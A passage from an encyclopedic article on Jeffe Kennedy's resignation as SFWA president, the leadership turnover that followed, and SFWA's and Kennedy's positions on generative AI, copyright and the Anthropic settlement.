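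Kennedy resigned on 1 August 2024, eleven months before the end of her second term, because caring for family members no longer left her enough time for the job. In her letter, quoted in SFWA's *Quark* (2024), she called serving "a privilege and an honor" and said she still believed in SFWA's mission.

The next day the board told members that it knew of "several other issues, both ongoing and recent", and that many of them came down to a need for greater transparency. It listed its future meetings and invited members to a town hall on 10 September. It would not discuss the staff departures. According to a passage quoted in File 770's *Pixel Scroll 8/2/24 We’re Off To Scroll The Pixels* (2024), the board did not think it ethical to make such matters public.

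One grievance among members concerned a statement on writers in crisis around the world, which SFWA had asked a committee to draft in 2022. File 770 reported that the committee produced a draft but the board never acted on it. In 2024, some members renewed the call for a statement because they wanted SFWA to respond to the plight of Palestinians in Gaza. Others doubted that such a statement fell within the organization's purpose, but supporters pointed out that SFWA had already made statements on Black Lives Matter and Ukraine.

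Jason Sanford, a long-time member who writes the newsletter *Genre Grapevine*, interviewed many insiders about what had gone wrong. They could say little on the record because of SFWA's broad non-disclosure policy. According to Friedman's summary, Sanford found no financial problems or scandals, only "managerial malaise" made worse by the organization's growth.

Anthony Eichenlaub, who became interim president two weeks after Kennedy left, gave members a compatible account. He described a vicious cycle in which board members took on too much, which burned them out and left volunteers with less to do and less say in how to do it. If he was right, the way SFWA worked was partly at fault, though Kennedy shared responsibility for that after three years as president.

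Nothing published so far shows that the turmoil caused her to resign. Her letter gives a specific reason that is enough to explain her decision, and neither Friedman's summary of Sanford's findings nor the board's messages contradict it. Readers may still suspect a connection because of the timing, and the non-disclosure agreements make it hard to rule out.

### Her successors

Chelsea Mueller, who had been vice president for only a month, took over on 1 August under the bylaws. She resigned on 15 August, also citing family and health reasons, and Eichenlaub succeeded her. He had been SFWA's secretary until Mueller, as president, made him vice president. "Most of our employees have resigned," he told members that day.

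Eichenlaub treated the interim presidency as his main job. The board began drafting a narrower confidentiality agreement to replace the existing ones. On 22 August it brought back Capobianco, who had first encouraged Kennedy to run, as an adviser for a year, and in October it hired Russell Davis for a transitional leadership position. In a message quoted in Locus' *Russell Davis joins SFWA leadership* (2024), Eichenlaub wrote that the resignations had shown how much SFWA depended on its staff and had exposed "flaws in the structure of our organization".

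In a special election in October, members chose Kate Ristau as the permanent successor over Christine Taylor-Butler, then a board member, and Jennifer Brozek, a former director-at-large. Fewer than 300 people voted for president, according to File 770's *2024 SFWA Special Election Results* (2024). Ristau took office on 1 November 2024, and Eichenlaub returned to the vice presidency. Isis Asare became executive director in June 2025.

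Ristau served out the rest of Kennedy's term and continued as president from 1 July 2025, as Locus reported in *SFWA 2025 Election Results* (2025). The presidency was not on the ballot in 2026. Ristau signed *Looking Back and Moving Forward* (2026), a letter to members dated 30 June, as board president.

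## SFWA's position on generative AI, and Kennedy's own remarks

In February 2023, in the last months of Kennedy's first term as president, the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting stories. For over a decade it had closed submissions only for server or software updates. Its editor, Neil Clarke, wrote that over 500 machine-written stories had arrived in under twenty days that month, fifty of them on the morning it closed submissions, according to Locus' *SFWA AI Statement*. They came from ChatGPT and other programs that run on large language models (LLMs), which learn to produce text from an enormous body of existing writing, their training data.

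Many writers also objected because developers had trained their models on large amounts of published work without asking or paying the authors. This complaint needs a different remedy from Clarke's, because paying for every book used in training would not stop people from sending *Clarkesworld* 500 bad stories.

SFWA's members disagreed about generative AI. In 2023 SFWA published links to more than sixty pieces on the subject that members had written or contributed to, and stressed that none of them was an official view. Susan Kaye Quinn wrote about the dangers of AI for artists, and Colt Leasure promised never to let it write his fiction. Dusk Peterson explained how to edit stories with it, and Charon Dunn contributed "Disco doesn't suck – and neither does AI art". Kennedy is not among the contributors.

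### The June 2023 statement

On 13 June 2023, SFWA's board published four principles in its *Current Statement on AI/ML Use* (ML is machine learning). The board was wary of giving advice because the technology was changing quickly and nobody had yet established how copyright law applied to it.

The board's first principle was that creators must be paid for the use of their work. It argued that AI systems seem to create art only because they incorporate the work of creative people, and that the companies had not acknowledged this debt. It said lawmakers, regulators and technologists should therefore make sure that creators were paid or that their work was kept out of the training data. The board presented this as a continuation of earlier SFWA campaigns, including Disney Must Pay. It acknowledged that members had "diverse opinions about how best to compensate writers", but did not concede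 any disagreement about whether companies owed payment.

On credit, the board wanted companies to disclose their training data so that authors could check whether their books were in it. It also warned writers about using AI tools. SFWA expects its members to credit all their co-authors, and the board didn't see how anyone could do that for text from a model trained on the work of thousands of authors. But nobody expects a novelist to credit every author she has read. The board's practical point is stronger. AI tools had sometimes returned passages from published works, so a writer who used one could publish someone else's sentences.

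The principle of privacy mainly concerned unpublished work. Writers show drafts to one another in online groups and send manuscripts to agents and publishers. Once someone pastes such a draft into another website, the author loses control of it, and it may leak or become training data. The board applied this principle even to programs that claim to detect AI-written text, which an editor with hundreds of suspicious submissions might well want to use. It thought editors should use them only with the author's informed consent, and it mentioned reports that they were inaccurate.

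Finally, the board asked fiction magazines to state their rules on AI clearly and forgive honest mistakes, and asked writers to be candid about the tools they used. Several magazines had announced that they would not consider work that came wholly or partly from AI, but "AI-written" and "AI-assisted" had no accepted definitions. The board planned to propose common definitions with the help of a new Emerging Technology Committee.

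The board also told SFWA's staff and volunteers to avoid deliberately using generative AI for any internal or published material, except to discuss the technology for educational purposes. It admitted that this was "not as clear a line as we would prefer". It gave members no such instruction. A reader of Locus called the whole statement "a cowardly non-statement", which is unfair given the demands it made on companies, but understandable if the reader had hoped for a ban.

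Later that year SFWA signed a joint call by 24 creators' organizations to governing bodies in the European Union and the United States. The National Writers Union had written it to protest how AI companies were using copyright exceptions in a 2019 EU directive. SFWA's *NWU Joint Action on AI Copyright Exceptions* explained that writers needed protection everywhere, or companies might relocate to avoid paying them. SFWA also encouraged authors to sign an Authors Guild open letter that asked AI companies to get writers' permission and pay them. Over 8,000 had already signed it.

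### The letters to the Copyright Office

In August 2023 the US Copyright Office asked for public comments on AI, and it received over 10,000. SFWA submitted its comments on 30 October, and Writer Beware's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* reproduces the letter in full. SFWA pointed out that AI companies paid for their hardware, electricity, offices and researchers, and that only creative workers had to supply their labor for free, "without even the courtesy of being asked for permission".

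SFWA wrote in the letter that magazine editors had to open every submission to avoid missing a real writer, and that rejecting a machine-written story took longer than generating one. It compared this to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone disables a website by flooding it with requests. SFWA feared that magazines would stop reading unsolicited stories, which would hurt new and marginalized writers most because they had no other way into the field.

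Novelists had told SFWA that AI-generated books were crowding theirs out on Amazon, and established authors were finding counterfeits under their names. People had also used AI to produce prequels and sequels set in copyrighted worlds, which authors normally license. SFWA also worried that writers might unknowingly infringe other authors' rights by publishing AI-generated text. The letter contains no figures for lost sales or income, so it is better evidence that AI was disrupting the market than that it had cost authors money.

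SFWA made four requests:

- Sellers should disclose any AI-created content that amounts to more than a trivial part of a work.
- Anyone registering the copyright in a text that mixes human and AI writing should estimate how much came from AI.
- Before registering such a text, the applicant should have to prove a license or other legal right to all the AI's training data. Without that proof, the law should presume that the text infringes somebody's copyright.
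- If there is ever a collective license, meaning a single agreement that covers many authors' works, it should cover only authors who have opted in.

These would do little about the flood of submissions. Two of them apply when someone registers a copyright, and a person who sends a magazine machine-written stories for quick money has little reason to register one. SFWA acknowledged in the letter that denying copyright to AI-generated work had not kept it off the market. Disclosure would help editors more, but only if submitters told the truth. One commenter at Writer Beware predicted that only honest people would follow the rules.

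Authors Alliance, which supports authors who want to use digital tools to reach wide audiences, gave the Copyright Office nearly the opposite advice. It considered training fair use, the US doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Courts weigh several factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the work. Authors Alliance argued that training serves a very different purpose from the books, and that a reader who wants a particular book won't accept a chatbot instead. It thought courts should consider only the market for that book, not for similar books or the author's other work. It also opposed new legislation while the technology was still developing.

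SFWA answered in a later reply comment, signed by its board and Legal Affairs Committee, that Authors Alliance had defined the market "to the point of absurdity". It said writers feared "a flood of trash" that would keep editors and readers from finding them, rather than brilliant computer novels. This harm is real, but it falls on writers whether or not a model was trained on their books. The statute SFWA quoted refers to the market for "the copyrighted work", which more easily fits Authors Alliance's narrower reading.

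The two groups also disagreed about what AI does for authors. Authors Alliance had heard from writers who used it to find ideas, edit late drafts, and produce marketing copy and book covers. It suggested that image generators let authors illustrate books when they might not otherwise be able to. SFWA replied that authors in that position had traditionally hired an artist.

Authors Alliance and SFWA also disagreed about licensing. Authors Alliance thought a license was unnecessary because training was fair use. It also thought licensing was unworkable because the datasets were huge, many copyright holders were impossible to find, and no suitable body existed to run the system. SFWA agreed that finding and paying authors would be hard but said that the companies should at least try. It rejected the complaint that so much data would be too expensive, saying that nobody would accept this excuse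 from a business that wanted free electricity or flour.

Meta, which develops its own language models, had argued that deals with individual copyright holders would cover only a tiny fraction of the data it needed. It had illustrated how models learn words with a sentence about Susan's aunt planting a flower. SFWA wrote that a model can learn those words almost anywhere but needs Tolkien's work for "Frodo and Gandalf faced the Balrog in Moria," and that Tolkien's fans would pay for an AI trained on his books. The example shows that famous authors could sell licenses, but a typical SFWA member may have qualified for membership with $1,000 in earnings and has no comparably famous work to license.

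SFWA's most distinctive argument concerned the stories that many science fiction and fantasy magazines had put online for free over the previous twenty years. The magazines still paid the authors, who kept their rights and wanted people to be able to read their work regardless of income. SFWA said that AI companies were exploiting this generosity and that authors might respond by moving their work behind paywalls. It quoted the novelist N. K. Jemisin, who had told the Copyright Office that if companies were just going to steal her work, she saw "no reason to continue sharing my work with the public".

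SFWA accepted that scholars could use AI to summarize books or trace connections between them. It expected many authors to allow training on their work if asked, but it insisted on their right to refuse.

### What became of the requests

The Copyright Office published its conclusions in several parts. Ohio State University Libraries' *Generative Artificial Intelligence* discusses Part 3, on training, alongside the first court rulings. The office concluded that some training would count as fair use and some would not, and it preferred to let a licensing market develop without government intervention.

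The most important ruling for book authors came in June 2025, in a lawsuit against Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Three authors had sued in August 2024, claiming that Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from "shadow libraries", collections of pirated copies, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. The legal podcast The Briefing (2025) explained that the judge ruled that training on the books was fair use and that Anthropic could scan print books it had bought, but not that it could keep a permanent library of pirated ones. In Law, disrupted's *Inside the Largest Copyright Recovery in History*, the authors' side said it disagreed with the ruling on training, but the case settled before trial.

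Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and a federal judge approved the settlement in July 2026. Charles Graeber, one of the three authors who sued, expected about $3,100 for each of his two books, according to NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*. He calculated that suing had still left him poorer because of the work he had turned down.

SFWA's complaint about piracy fared much better than its demand for consent. Under the 2025 ruling, a company that buys a copy of a novel can train on it even if the author objects. The ruling is less helpful for free online stories because companies don't need to buy or pirate them.

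SFWA's argument about market harm may still matter. Meta won a similar case in 2025 because the authors who sued it offered no evidence that its training had affected the market for their books. In another case, a court rejected fair use for a legal research tool trained on a competitor's material. An author who could document lost sales might therefore do better than those who sued Meta, but a count of submissions to *Clarkesworld* would not be enough.

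The collective license is still only a proposal. *Generative AI*, a November 2025 talk by a Berkeley law professor (Samuelson, 2025), listed it as a possible compromise. The law professor Matthew Sag argues that licensing cannot solve the training-data problem at all. Umair Kazi of the Authors Guild said in NPR's report that licensing deals were still rare because the big AI companies were all in court over training.

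SFWA's rules on LLMs have become stricter since Kennedy left. On 19 December 2025, under Ristau, SFWA announced that works written entirely with LLMs could not compete for the Nebula Awards, and that authors who had used LLMs in part would have to disclose it to voters. *SFWA changes Nebula Award rules* (Sanford, 2025) recounts that members were furious that partly LLM-written works could compete at all, and that SFWA reversed the rule within hours. The replacement excludes anything that an LLM wrote "either wholly or partially" and disqualifies works whose authors used one at any point in the writing process. In an apology the following week, SFWA said that it had "actually made things worse" and that it did not accept LLM-created works for membership either. Over 1,900 people answered SFWA's survey on LLM use, according to its *Updates from the Board on AI* (2026). AI still got into SFWA's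 own magazine, *Planetside*, which had to take down a scammer's work in the summer of 2026. In SFWA's *Our Heads Are Better Than AI*, Ristau explained that *Planetside* had trusted the scammers' credits because they had already got into other major publications.

### Kennedy's own remarks

The 2023 documents give the board's position, but Kennedy has also discussed AI herself on her podcast, *First Cup of Coffee*. In December 2022, she compared AI-generated art to a crisis over clip art in the early 1990s and explained why she was not worried about AI "creatively supplanting humans". On 12 June 2023, the day before the board's statement came out, she raised a concern about a cover designer who offered authors a discount if they approved AI-generated art. The subject affects her directly because she chooses the covers of her self-published books.

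On 19 September 2025, a few weeks after Anthropic agreed to settle, Kennedy discussed how authors could navigate copyright law and generative AI, along with advice on making a writing career last. Her published summaries of these two episodes list the topics but not her conclusions.

On 2 June 2025, Kennedy said, "You shouldn't be using generative AI at all to write your books." She included authors who write a book themselves and use AI only to edit it. Otherwise, she asked, why were they doing this? In 2023, the SFWA board had only asked writers to be careful and candid. Her view is closer to the Nebula rule that SFWA adopted six months after her remarks.

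In the same episode she read out a post by a romance author who had hoped that AI would handle the commercial books and leave more energy for personal projects, but who found that fixing the AI's prose took longer than writing from scratch. Kennedy was scathing about the search for shortcuts but sympathized with the plan, because she had once had a similar one. After her essay collection came out, she was working on a nonfiction book whose premise made people's eyes roll back in their heads. She decided to "bang out" a romance novel, which she assumed would be easy, and live on the proceeds while she did her real writing. That novel became *Rogue's Pawn*, which she spent years trying to sell.

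She was also uneasy about how authors accused one another of using AI. The young adult novelist Victoria Aveyard had posted that AI had written a traditionally published book, without naming it or giving evidence. Kennedy identified the book in about two minutes but refused to name it because she had no evidence either. Others had warned that vague accusations lead to witch hunts, and Kennedy thought Aveyard had mistaken their warnings for a defense of AI.

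Kennedy had just had a similar problem. The distributor Findaway Voices rejected her audiobook of *Strange Familiar* because its checks classified the human narrator as digital. Several others had the same trouble that week. It took over a week of messages to get the book approved.

In June 2026 Kennedy described the collection of training data from the internet as stealing. She said that AI companies were "going to have to pay us", because AI-generated text was filling the internet and making their models "dumber". The leading models had kept improving, so her reason for expecting payment was mistaken. She also repeated a remark from an interview she had seen quoted online, that AI is data, which can only look backwards, while creativity looks forwards.
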